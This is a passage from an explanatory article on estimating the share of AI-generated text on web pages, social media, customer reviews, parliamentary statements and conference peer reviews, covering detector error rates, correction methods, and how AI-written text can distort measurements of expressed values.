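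A false-positive rate measured on one collection may also be badly wrong for another. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. Someone who assumed a 1% false-positive rate and a sensitivity of 0.8 for the mixed pages would estimate that AI wrote 35% of them, even though they predate ChatGPT.

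The wrong flags tended to cluster on the same websites, which suggests that page templates triggered the detector. To rule out early AI text, Visokay and colleagues ran a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. Pew Research Center got an error rate of about 1% on old pages with the free Open Pangram, but it used a different cut-off and text extraction method. The error rate therefore depends on the whole procedure, so researchers can't copy it from another study.

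### Old pages and new pages

Pew Research Center sampled 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. In the last crawl, 10% of the pages scored at least 0.2, the centre's cut-off for meaningful signs of AI writing or editing. That crawl included many pages from before ChatGPT's release. Among pages dated after the release, the share was 35%.

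Only 10% to 15% of the pages have a publication date in their code, and they are not a random sample. News stories and blog posts probably carry dates more often than small businesses' home pages do. The centre also compared Open Pangram with the commercial Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96% of them. Two detectors that each call most pages human will agree on most pages even by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this and has a maximum of 1, was 0.61. The two detectors gave similar totals partly because the centre chose the 0.2 cut-off to bring Open Pangram into line with Pangram 3.3.

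Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, tried to sample new websites. They drew web addresses from the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages, and took the oldest copy of each from between August 2022 and May 2025. They kept only English text and ran the detector Pangram v3 on the longest paragraph if it had at least 100 words. Pangram v3 had performed best in the team's own tests, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. By mid-2025, it classified about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT.

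This is the share of pages flagged by the detector, uncorrected for its errors. A page may have been online for years before the Archive first saved it, which would make the AI share of new sites look too low. The sample also uses one paragraph to represent each page, so the detector can miss AI text elsewhere on the page or count the whole page because of a single AI-written passage.

The two figures of 35% describe different things, so they don't confirm each other. Pew Research Center's figure is an average over dated pages from the end of 2022 to July 2026. That period includes the first months after ChatGPT's release, when AI text was still rare, so the share among the most recent dated pages is probably higher than 35%. Dolezal and colleagues' figure covers only sites that were new in mid-2025.

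Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) has the highest estimate. Graphite, a digital marketing agency, took 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026. It averaged the results of three commercial detectors and counted an article as AI if most of its text appeared to be AI-generated or AI-assisted. (One detector only classifies whole articles, so Graphite counted its "mixed" results as AI.) By this measure, 36% of new articles were primarily AI-generated within a year of ChatGPT's release, and 48% after two years. The share has stayed at about half since early 2025.

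In Graphite's tests, the detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of the articles from before ChatGPT, and on average missed no more than 2% of articles that three recent models had written for the test. With these error rates, the correction formula lowers the estimated AI share only slightly, from 49.9% to 49.6%. But the models wrote the test articles from short summaries, and Graphite didn't test AI drafts that a person had reworked. The detectors may miss far more of these, in which case the true share would be higher.

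### Correcting the flags on five million pages

Visokay and colleagues included the correction in a statistical model of the whole web archive. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages, each with at least 500 characters of main text, from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026.

Visokay and colleagues also sorted websites by PageRank, which scores a site highly if many other high-scoring sites link to it. The most connected tier contains a few hundred sites, such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's website. The least connected tier contains 90% of all sites, including small businesses and personal pages. They sampled from six tiers separately because a simple random sample contains few pages of the rarer kinds. Pew Research Center's samples from 2026, for example, included only 669 .gov pages, and the detector flagged about five of them.

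The model is Bayesian, which means that it starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and narrows the range as data come in. It works as follows:

1. Each page has an unknown true status, human or AI. For English pages, which both detectors score, the probability that both flag a page is s × S₁ × S₂ + (1 − s) × F₁ × F₂. Here S₁ and S₂ are the two sensitivities and F₁ and F₂ the two false-positive rates. Similar formulas cover one flag and no flags.
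2. The 30 crawls from before January 2022 serve as controls. Nearly every flag in them must be a false positive, so they give separate false-positive rates for different languages, text lengths, tiers and domain endings.
3. Benchmarks of known AI text give the sensitivities.
4. The AI share, s, differs between types of page and changes smoothly over time. Types that have something in common, such as the same language, inform each other's estimates.
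5. The researchers weight each type by its number of pages in the crawl, so that the result describes the archive and not just their sample.

The estimated AI share in August 2026 is 23.6%, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share is 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most connected. The two least connected tiers of sites account for almost four-fifths of the increase since December 2021.

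The share also differs by language and type of site. It is 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It is 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on both .edu and .gov sites. A researcher who compared the values expressed on English pages with those on other pages might therefore mistake an effect of AI-written text for a cultural difference.

#### What the old crawls cannot provide

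Pages from before 2022 show how often the detectors mistake human writing for AI text, but not how much AI text they miss, because those pages contain almost none. Each detector's sensitivity, the share of AI text it catches, must therefore come from benchmarks, and the ones used for Open Pangram are out of date. Visokay and colleagues left out a benchmark with texts from fairly recent models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, because Open Pangram's developers had trained the detector on part of the same collection. Including that benchmark would have raised the detector's measured sensitivity on fully AI-generated English text from 0.725 to 0.899 and lowered the estimated AI share by about a fifth.

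The remaining texts come mostly from language models of 2023. The researchers must therefore assume that the detector catches text from newer models about as often as text from these older ones. Their statistical model lets each error rate shift once after 2021, by an estimated amount, and then keeps it constant until August 2026. If each generation of language models is harder to detect than the last, the estimates of the AI share and its recent growth are both too low.

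The evidence on how well detectors catch text from newer models is mixed. He et al. warn that free detectors fail to identify text from the newest ones. But Open Pangram flagged 94% of the co-written texts, which came from current models. The fitted model's published parameters imply that Open Pangram catches about 93% of AI pages in English after 2021, a higher rate than in the benchmarks. If the benchmark figure of 72.5% were right instead, a rough calculation with the correction formula would raise the English AI share from 33% to about 42%.

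The false-positive rate may have changed too, for instance because people imitate AI writing, and a rise in false positives looks the same in the data as a rise in the AI share. Visokay and colleagues used a small subsample to test a version of their model that let the false-positive rate drift gradually throughout the later years. The estimated AI share at the end of the series was between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. With no change in the error rates, the estimate for the full data was 27.7%. The other versions that allowed a single shift gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% therefore depends on the assumption of a single shift and is much too narrow to reflect the actual uncertainty.

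The estimate depends in practice on Open Pangram, because the second detector, Binoculars, adds little. Binoculars flagged only 8–13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, and in the fitted model it is little better than guessing. This is so although the two detectors work differently and should be able to correct each other. Their mistakes on human text were almost independent, with both flagging 5,278 of the old English-language pages, against 5,422 expected by chance.

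The model also puts the AI share in 2019 at between 0.8% and 4.9%, depending on the tier, although the true figure must have been close to zero. An error of a few points is small next to the later increase, but it matters for the most connected sites, where the estimate for 2026 is only 11.6%.

### Why 10%, 24%, 35% and half can all be defensible

The estimates count different things:

| Study | What it counts | Period | AI share | Corrected for detector errors? |
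|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% | No |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% | No |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language with at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | 24% | Yes |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites | Mid-2025 | 35% | No |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% | No |

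Page age explains most of the difference between 10% and 35% within Pew Research Center's data. Page type probably explains much of the difference between Dolezal and colleagues' 35% and Graphite's 50%, because Graphite's sample contains only articles and Dolezal and colleagues' sample also includes other kinds of page. Articles are an obvious use for a language model because they are long stretches of prose that a business can publish cheaply to attract visitors from search engines.

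The difference between Pew Research Center's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 24% is harder to explain, because both studies cover old and new pages from Common Crawl and rely on Open Pangram. Accounting for language widens the gap, since Visokay and colleagues' figure for English pages alone is 33%.

The two results differ partly because Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text, and only 58% of all captured pages met their minimum. If the same proportion applies to English pages and the rest contain no AI text, their 33% becomes 19% of all English pages. Missed AI text could explain the remaining difference. If Pew Research Center's procedure had a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 10% of pages when the true share was 19%. The two results can therefore be compatible, but nobody has measured the procedure's sensitivity. Visokay and colleagues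 calculate that their own detector would flag 13–19% of all English pages. They write that this range brackets the 10%, but 10% is below the range.

The estimates also seem to conflict on growth. Graphite finds that the AI share of new articles has stopped rising, while Visokay and colleagues find that the AI share of all pages is rising faster than before. A stable AI share of new pages does keep raising the share of all pages, but by less each year. If a web of 1,000 human-written pages gains 200 pages a year, half of them AI-written, the AI share is 8.3% after one year, 14.3% after two and 18.8% after three. A plateau in the AI share of new pages therefore can't explain an acceleration by itself. Other kinds of page may be catching up with articles, people may be publishing more pages or rewriting old ones with AI, or the detectors' errors may have changed.

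All the studies in the table use a Pangram detector, although Graphite combines it with two others, so their agreement on a steep rise is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. A study by He and colleagues provides a more independent check because it uses Binoculars. To make the detector reliable, they discarded pages with little prose or a lot of repeated text and kept about a fifth of the pages they had collected. They then classified each website from the scores of 15 of its pages. In tests, this method wrongly flagged 0.12% of human websites from 2014 and missed 1.5% of websites they had filled with AI text. The careful filtering may be why Binoculars worked so much better for them than for Visokay and colleagues.

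They found that 20.9% of the English-language sites archived between January and July 2026 were mostly AI-generated, up from 2.0% in late 2022. They consider this a lower bound because the method may miss text from the newest models. The method also rarely classifies AI-edited human text as AI-generated. When they had models polish the text of 328 human sites, it flagged fewer than 1%. The 20.9% figure is therefore closer than the others to s in the simple mixing equation, which applies to AI-generated text. However, it is a share of sites rather than pages, and it covers only sites with enough prose to test.

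None of these figures measures how often people read AI text, which matters for imitation. The most connected sites have the lowest AI share, so readers may encounter less AI text than page counts suggest. But He and colleagues ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, and about two-thirds returned at least one mostly AI-generated site in the top 20 results.

### More cheerful and more alike

The error in a value measure also depends on A − H, the gap between AI and human scores in the mixing equation. Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about what AI text does to the web, using monthly samples from the Internet Archive. For each belief they chose a measurable quantity and correlated it with the amount of AI text in each month's sample:

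| Belief about the web as AI text spreads | What they measured | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become less diverse | Similarity of meaning between sites | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Writing becomes more cheerful | Share of texts with positive sentiment | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| False claims become more common | Rate of factually incorrect statements | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Pages link less to outside sources | Density of outbound links | −0.12 | 0.48 |
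| Texts become padded | How far a text can be compressed | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Individual styles disappear | Similarity of writing style between sites | 0.24 | 0.17 |

(The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if there were no real relationship.) Only the first two beliefs passed the test, and both would also pass a stricter threshold that corrects for running six tests. Average similarity in meaning was about a third higher among AI sites (0.070) than among other sites (0.053), but it was low in both groups.

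The other four results don't rule out an effect of AI. With only 33 monthly samples, the data are compatible with a correlation for style anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5. In a survey by the same team, 83% of American adults agreed that individual writing styles are disappearing, and these data don't show whether they are right.

Monthly correlations are also weak evidence for the two beliefs that passed. The AI share rose through most of the period, so anything else that rose over the same months would correlate with it. Comparing the sites directly is more informative. The average positive-sentiment score was 0.70 for AI-generated or AI-assisted sites and 0.34 for the rest. If the human sites stayed at 0.34 and the AI share rose from zero to 35%, the average for all sites would rise to 0.47. A researcher who treated sentiment as a measure of how people feel would report a large increase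 in optimism.

But the comparison doesn't show that AI made those texts more positive, because the people and businesses that use AI differ from those that don't. He and colleagues found that mostly AI-generated sites are more likely than other sites to sell goods and services and less likely to be personal. Sales copy is cheerful whoever writes it, so if AI tools lead shops to publish more pages, the web's text will become more positive on average even if the models don't change the tone of any text.

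Research on other kinds of text also suggests that the effect isn't universal. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) reports that AI text is consistently more neutral than human text, but that findings differ on whether it is more positive or more negative. One study in the survey found less fear and anger in AI-written news, and another found that AI-written hotel reviews were more emotional than human ones. The loss of diversity may also depend on the type of text. In *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025), AI-generated news articles increased the range of meanings within a topic, although their similarity scores varied less. Researchers correcting a value series for AI text therefore have to measure A − H separately for each kind of writing.

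## Social media posts, customer reviews and public statements

People write posts, reviews and complaints largely to express an opinion, so researchers rely heavily on them to measure public values. These are also the hardest texts to test for AI writing. Many posts are only a sentence or two long. Their informal style differs from the edited prose that many detectors were trained on, and a reply that quotes another post mixes two people's words. Platforms also restrict bulk access, so researchers depend on archives, data brokers or volunteers who share what they see. beSpacific's *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* quotes a post in which the detector company Pangram describes social media as much harder to study than news articles or research papers.

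### How length affects a detector

Many detectors average a score over a text's tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read. (An English token is about three-quarters of a word.) In a short text, a few odd words can move the average a long way. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what happens when someone sets a cut-off on long texts and then applies it to short ones. If human texts have the same average score at every length, and the scores follow a bell curve, then

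false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

Here n₀ is the text length at which the user set the cut-off, n is the length of the text being tested, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The cut-off is z standard deviations above the average human score at length n₀, and z is 2.33 for a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate rises to 5% for texts half as long as n₀ and to 12% for texts a quarter as long.

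This formula describes real detectors only in part. Janga and Zhan tested three detectors on Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews, with AI text from two open models. They set each cut-off to flag about 5% of 200-token human texts. With these cut-offs, Binoculars flagged 29% of ten-token human texts. A simpler detector, which scores only how predictable the words are, flagged 1%. Human text scores as less predictable when there is little context, so this detector rarely flags short human texts, but it rarely flags short AI texts either.

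Setting a separate cut-off for each text length fixes the false-positive rate, but the detector still catches a smaller share of AI texts as they get shorter. With false positives held near 5%, Binoculars caught 59% of AI texts at 200 tokens, 29% at 100, 22% at 50 and 11% at 10.

Low sensitivity also magnifies other errors when a researcher applies the correction formula from the previous section. If the texts are 50 tokens long and the researcher assumes a false-positive rate of 5% when it is 6.7%, the formula gives an AI share of 10% for a collection with no AI text. At 200 tokens, the same mistake gives 3%. Errors of this size are realistic, because Janga and Zhan saw the rate vary by about 1.7 points when they redrew their samples at random. The rate varied more between kinds of text. At 50 tokens, the simpler detector flagged 13.2% of human Wikipedia passages but only 0.8% of human news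 passages, using the same cut-off for both.

Detectors trained on labelled examples can do better on short texts. The one trained in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was about 94% accurate on texts under 150 characters and over 98% on longer ones. But the test texts came from the same collection as the training texts, which makes the task easier. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), every detector got worse as the researchers cut student essays from about 300 words to 50.

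Most studies discard short texts. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, collected 38 million Reddit comments and kept only the 9 million with at least 250 tokens, so their results don't cover the other three-quarters.

### Medium, Quora and Reddit up to 2024

Sun and colleagues ran their detector on 1.17 million articles from the blogging site Medium, 245,000 answers from the question-and-answer site Quora and 982,000 Reddit comments. The texts date from January 2022 to October 2024 (July 2024 for Reddit) and are at least 150 characters long. They trained the detector on model-written texts and on human texts that models had polished, so the results include both.

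On Medium, the share of text flagged as AI-written rose from about 2% before ChatGPT to 37% in October 2024. On Quora, it peaked at 39% in August 2023 and then fell to about 20% by autumn 2024. The abstract of Sun and colleagues' paper gives only the peak, and La Cava and colleagues later cited roughly 40% for both sites. Sun and colleagues suggest that Quora's launch of its own chatbot service, Poe, caused a temporary surge. The detector may also have missed text from newer models, though that should have lowered the Medium figure too.

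On Reddit, the detector flagged 1.3% of comments before ChatGPT and 2.45% in July 2024. It also flagged 1.7% of older comments known to be written by people. If it catches nearly all AI text, the AI share in July 2024 was about 1% after correcting for false positives.

La Cava and colleagues also found little AI text on Reddit. They ran Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable a text is, on comments posted in 51 forums between 2022 and 2024. They counted a comment as AI-written only if the estimated probability was at least 99%. The highest monthly shares were 8.5% in a forum for teenagers, 7.7% in one for men's fashion and 6.3% in one for science questions. The share in the politics forum never exceeded 1.3%.

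These figures depend heavily on the cut-off. Lowering it from 99% to 95% doubles the estimate, and nobody has a set of Reddit comments with known authorship to show which is right. The detector also flagged comments in the teenagers' forum from before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues attribute those comments to earlier text generators because many were repetitive and had no punctuation. But teenagers can write that way too, and a detector that relies on predictability may flag their comments.

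Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, also tested 3,000 comments of at least 100 words posted to political forums on Reddit in 2024. The commercial detector GPTZero gave fewer than 1% of them a score above 0.5. Brooks and colleagues say moderators may have removed AI comments, or the detector may work poorly on this kind of text.

A more recent study, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), compares posts from 2021–22 with posts from 2024–25 but gives no AI share for Reddit. Turning detector scores into a share would require sample AI texts that represent everything models write on Reddit, which the researchers don't claim to have. They estimate only whether AI posts increased faster in forums where people seek information than in comparison forums. The extra increase was between 2.1 and 3.4 percentage points,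 depending on which language model wrote the sample texts. For comments, the detector separated human from AI text only partially, so there is no sound estimate of the current AI share of Reddit comments.

### "Nearly half" of long LinkedIn posts

*AI writing is now a problem everywhere on social media* (Moore, July 2026) reported that AI had written nearly half of all long posts on LinkedIn. The underlying study is by Pangram, which measured the share at 41% using a detector it sells.

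According to PPC Land, Pangram released a browser extension in April 2026 that scans posts as people scroll past them. Some users agreed to share their results, which gave the company 1,002,627 different posts of at least 50 words from five platforms. The Decoder lists the share that the detector classified as fully AI-generated between April and June 2026:

| Platform | 50–250 words | Over 250 words |
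|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

The study measures what these users saw, and 404 Media notes that the company presents it that way. Platforms choose which posts to show each user, and people who install an AI detector probably don't follow the same accounts as everyone else. The overall share of posts flagged also depends on which platforms these users spend time on. LinkedIn supplied a third of the scanned posts but nearly two-thirds of the flagged ones, so the share would have been lower for a group that used LinkedIn less.

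The 31% for Medium is lower than the 37% that Sun and colleagues found in 2024, but this isn't evidence of a decline, because their detector also counted human texts polished with AI and they sampled published articles rather than articles that users happened to see.

Outside tests of Pangram's detector give mixed results. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran it on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, and it made no mistakes. Only 50 of the human texts were Reddit posts, so the result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 6% on such posts. The texts also came from a public benchmark, where authorship is clear-cut. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared an older version of Pangram with GPTZero on published news articles. Of the 500 articles that Pangram had flagged as AI-written, GPTZero classified 108 as human-written. One detector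 must be wrong about each of those 108, but the comparison can't show which.

A false-positive rate of 6% wouldn't change the conclusion that LinkedIn contains a lot of AI text, but it could account for the entire 3% on short Reddit posts. Rutgers University's *Social AI Feed Detector*, a browser extension for an academic study, collects similar data on X and LinkedIn from volunteers. Its data could provide a check from outside the industry.

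### Automated accounts and people with assistants

An AI-written post can come from software that posts without a person reading each text, or from someone who asked a model for help. Researchers should remove automated accounts, because one operator can run thousands of them and their posts represent nobody else's opinion. But a person who asked a model for help does hold a view, although the model may alter how it comes across (a later section covers this). Detectors analyse only the wording, so they can't distinguish the two.

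An account's history gives some clues about whether it is automated. La Cava and colleagues found that all the Reddit comments flagged as AI-written came from about 2% of active users. After the first wave of adoption, roughly a fifth of these users' comments were flagged. Fully automated accounts should have a much higher proportion, so these users look more like people who use an assistant now and then. However, the strict cut-off for flagging comments misses a lot of AI text, and some of the accounts could still be automated.

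Platforms have better evidence, such as how fast an account posts, but they publish little of it. Fortune (2026) reports that LinkedIn blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comments a day, and that a company representative defended members who use AI to refine their own thoughts. Blocked comments never appear on the site, so we can't tell from their number how many of the remaining posts come from automated accounts.

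### Customer reviews

In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) studied AI use in reviews without using an AI-text detector. They obtained 13.8 million reviews from Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses, through a data provider and used those from 2023 and 2024. They listed the dates on which OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices. If people use AI to write reviews, the reviews might change just after those dates.

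Many other things can change in the same week, so the team used verified reviews for comparison. Trustpilot links these to a confirmed purchase or experience, which makes them harder to fake. The team subtracted the change in verified reviews around each date from the change in unverified ones. This removes effects that are equal for both kinds, such as those of a holiday season that affects them equally.

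In the seven days after an event such as an AI model release or a price cut, unverified reviews became more negative than verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. The shift was modest, and strongest for businesses with very many or very few reviews. New models caused most of it and also brought short bursts of reviewing, while price cuts had little influence.

Lerman and colleagues think that firms are using AI to attack their competitors. They acknowledge that Trustpilot, which deletes about 6% of submitted reviews as fake, may just be better at removing fake praise. A new model could also make complaints easier to write, so that more unhappy customers post them. Star ratings would still fall, but the reviews would express real opinions. This is the fourth route from the first section, a change in who posts and how much.

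The study can't estimate the share of Trustpilot reviews written with AI, as its authors state, because it captures only the immediate response to a new model or price cut and misses everyone who was already using AI. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) tests how AI-generated reviews affect hotel recommendations. It starts from 56,593 TripAdvisor reviews written between 2002 and 2012 and has models generate versions of them, so it doesn't provide an AI share for hotel reviews either.

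### Complaints, press releases and parliamentary texts

Public statements are easier to test because they are longer and institutions keep dated archives. The dissertation *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* uses the mixture method described in the section on scientific papers, and finds AI-assisted text in consumer complaints, corporate press releases, job postings and United Nations press releases. When the method was checked on human and AI press releases mixed in known proportions, its estimates were within 3.3 percentage points of the truth. The AI press releases were generated for this check, so the estimates may still depend on the choice of prompts.

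Brooks and colleagues ran GPTZero on 8,326 press releases from the United Nations' country teams. It flagged (scored at least 0.5) fewer than 1% of those from before 2022, 1.6% in 2022, 12.5% in 2023 and as many as 20% in 2024. Because it flagged so few of the early releases, false positives can't explain the rise unless the style of human-written releases changed abruptly. But some of the flagged releases may be machine translations of statements that staff wrote in another language.

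Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, examined 4,209 written statements from the British Parliament and 13,565 motions from the Swedish one. Their classifier gives every word and pair of words a weight, adds up the weights and flags the text if the sum is high enough. They trained it on parliamentary texts from before ChatGPT and on versions that recent Google and OpenAI models wrote from summaries of those texts. They then applied it to whole texts and to single paragraphs:

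| UK, by year | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged | Sweden, by session | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 0.1% | 3.5% | 2021–22 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 0.1% | 4.4% | 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% | 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% | 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2026 (to April) | 2.1% | 15.5% | 2025–26 (to April) | 6.5% | 9.4% |

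The texts in the first row for each country predate ChatGPT, so that row serves as a false-positive rate. Subtracting it leaves about 13% of British statements and 8% of Swedish motions from the latest period with at least one AI paragraph. None of the texts included a disclosure of AI use.

The Swedish parliament's rate of AI use is three times the British rate when whole texts are counted, but lower than the British rate when paragraphs are counted. The genres also differ, since the British texts are ministers' statements announcing policy and the Swedish texts are members' motions proposing it.

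The increase over time may be partly an artefact of the classifier. It was trained on text from models available in 2026, so it may detect their writing better than that of the models people used in 2023. The AI-written texts in its training data were all generated from summaries, so it may also miss texts that people wrote and a model polished. The true share could therefore be higher than the table shows, especially in the earlier years.

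### When uneven AI use looks like a difference in values

AI use varies a lot between groups of writers. Sun and colleagues found that Medium articles about technology and software development had the highest AI shares. The dissertation finds that AI use in consumer complaints differs between regions and demographic groups. Lerman and colleagues cite earlier research that found AI reviews were more common for businesses with few visitors.

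Differences in AI share between platforms can look like differences in values. Suppose that on both Reddit and LinkedIn, 40% of human posts and 60% of AI posts support some value. Pangram's AI shares for shorter posts are 3% on Reddit and 30% on LinkedIn. Measured support would then be 40.6% on Reddit and 46% on LinkedIn, a gap of 5.4 points even though human support is the same on both platforms.

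The gap between human and AI scores can also reverse from one type of forum to another. La Cava and colleagues used classifiers to score Reddit comments for support, admiration and conflict. In forums for information and personal advice, comments flagged as AI-written expressed more support than the others, but in debate forums they expressed less support and less conflict. The spread of AI comments could therefore make political debate seem less hostile even if nobody had become more tolerant.

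Some reported differences between groups are weak evidence because of how the samples were chosen. Sun and colleagues selected only Medium authors with at least one flagged article. Among these, authors with at most 1,000 followers had the highest average AI share, at 54%, but that figure doesn't describe all Medium authors with so few followers.

The detector may also create a difference by making more mistakes on one group's writing. In the dissertation's tests, seven detectors from the early ChatGPT period wrongly flagged more than half of the English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but almost none of those by American eighth-graders. The non-native speakers used more predictable words, which these detectors treat as a sign of AI. The detectors flagged their essays far less often after the researchers had ChatGPT edit the vocabulary to sound more native.

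*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) found a much smaller gap on Reddit. An old OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of other posts, and some of the flagged posts may have been AI-written. Newer detectors may be fairer, but researchers need to check this for each group they compare. If they delete every flagged post, a biased detector will remove a larger share of genuine posts from some groups than from others, and the average of the remaining posts will shift even if no one used AI.

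## Peer reviews: what reviewers value, and what AI reviews value

Scientific conferences ask several researchers to review each paper before deciding whether to accept it. Reviewers list the paper's strengths and weaknesses and give it a score. In doing so, they state what they count as good research and how well the paper meets that standard, more explicitly than people usually do in posts or on web pages.

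The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. Most papers get at least three reviews, so researchers can compare AI and human verdicts on the same paper, a comparison they can't make with web pages.

### How many reviews are AI-written

The first estimates came from the mixture method. The highest was for EMNLP 2023, a language-processing conference, where models had substantially modified an estimated 16.9% of review sentences (recounted in Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026, *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*).

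*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* tested the method on reviews as it did on press releases, and found an error below 2.4%. Proofreading with ChatGPT could not by itself explain the rise after 2022. Reviews for the Nature family of journals showed no significant rise, so the conference figures don't describe peer review in general. At ICLR 2024, the word "commendable" was almost ten times as likely to appear in a sentence as before. Counting words of praise would make this look like a large rise in approval.

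*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) counted whole reviews instead of sentences. GPTZero flagged 17.4% of all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. It also flagged about 1.7% of the reviews from 2018 to 2023, and nearly all of those must be false positives. Subtracting them leaves 15.8%, which is a lower bound because the team didn't correct for AI text that the detector missed. With a very strict cut-off, the estimate falls to about 7%. Almost half of the papers had at least one flagged review.

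The best-known figure is for ICLR 2026. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, used Pangram's EditLens detector to classify the reviews and found that 15,899 of them, or 21%, were classified as fully AI-generated. More than half showed some AI involvement. The 21% excludes heavily edited reviews, which EditLens classifies separately, although some later accounts describe it as "generated or heavily edited".

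### Checking the 21%

Pangram sells the detector, and *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that its report was not peer reviewed. But in the company's control test on reviews from 2022, EditLens mistook only about one human review in 1,000 for lightly AI-edited and none for fully AI-generated. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, cites internal and external audits that put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%. Unless the detector does much worse on recent human writing, false positives on unaided reviews can't explain the 21%.

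The boundary between generating and editing is much less certain. *Sem-Detect*, a detector that analyses the meaning of reviews as well as their style, provides the closest thing to an independent check. On the reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers, the two detectors gave these results:

| Class | EditLens | *Sem-Detect* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Human text refined by AI | 32% | 61% |
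| Fully human | 44% | 34% |

Both detectors find AI involvement in more than half of the reviews, but they differ almost fivefold on how many a model wrote outright. Nobody knows the true authorship of these reviews, so the comparison can't show which detector is right. The higher figure may be too high, because in a test by Saha and colleagues on 50,156 reviews, detectors often classified human reviews as AI-written when a model had only polished them.

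*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) checked Pangram's detector against 58 ICLR 2026 reviews that submitting authors had publicly accused of being AI-generated. The detector classified 86% of them as fully AI-generated and 3% as fully human. This suggests that it catches blatant cases, but those are the easiest to detect, and some authors may have consulted the detector before making the accusation.

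*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at another conference, ICML 2026. Even where the conference had banned AI, Pangram's detector classified only 52% of reviews as human-written. But only 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said in an anonymous survey that they had used a language model. Others may have concealed their use or not answered the survey. The ban also exempted accidental use through tools such as grammar checkers, which could leave traces in a review even if the reviewer didn't think of it as AI use.

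ICLR requires reviewers to disclose AI use, and treats a detector's result only as a reason for a person to examine the review. For measuring values, the safest reading is that models had some part in more than half of the ICLR 2026 reviews, and that the share written entirely by models could be from about 5% to a little over 20%.

### What AI reviews praise and criticise

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used Pangram's labels to compare what human and AI reviews value. They selected about 9,000 ICLR 2026 papers that had both a fully human and a fully AI-generated review, and took one of each. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, code the 18,000 reviews in three steps:

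1. It read a set of reviews and proposed categories of strengths and weaknesses, with definitions.
2. It merged overlapping categories into a shorter list.
3. It picked up to three strengths and three weaknesses from that list for each review.

The table shows how much more or less often AI reviews named a criterion than human reviews did:

| Criterion | As a strength | As a weakness |
|---|---|---|
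| Clarity | 32% less | 58% less |
| Relevance | 32% less | rarely named |
| Impact | 22% less | – |
| Novelty | 5% less | – |
| Reproducibility | 136% more | 77% more |
| Scalability | 49% more | 111% more |
| Practical application | 69% more | 38% more |
| Generalization | – | 70% more |

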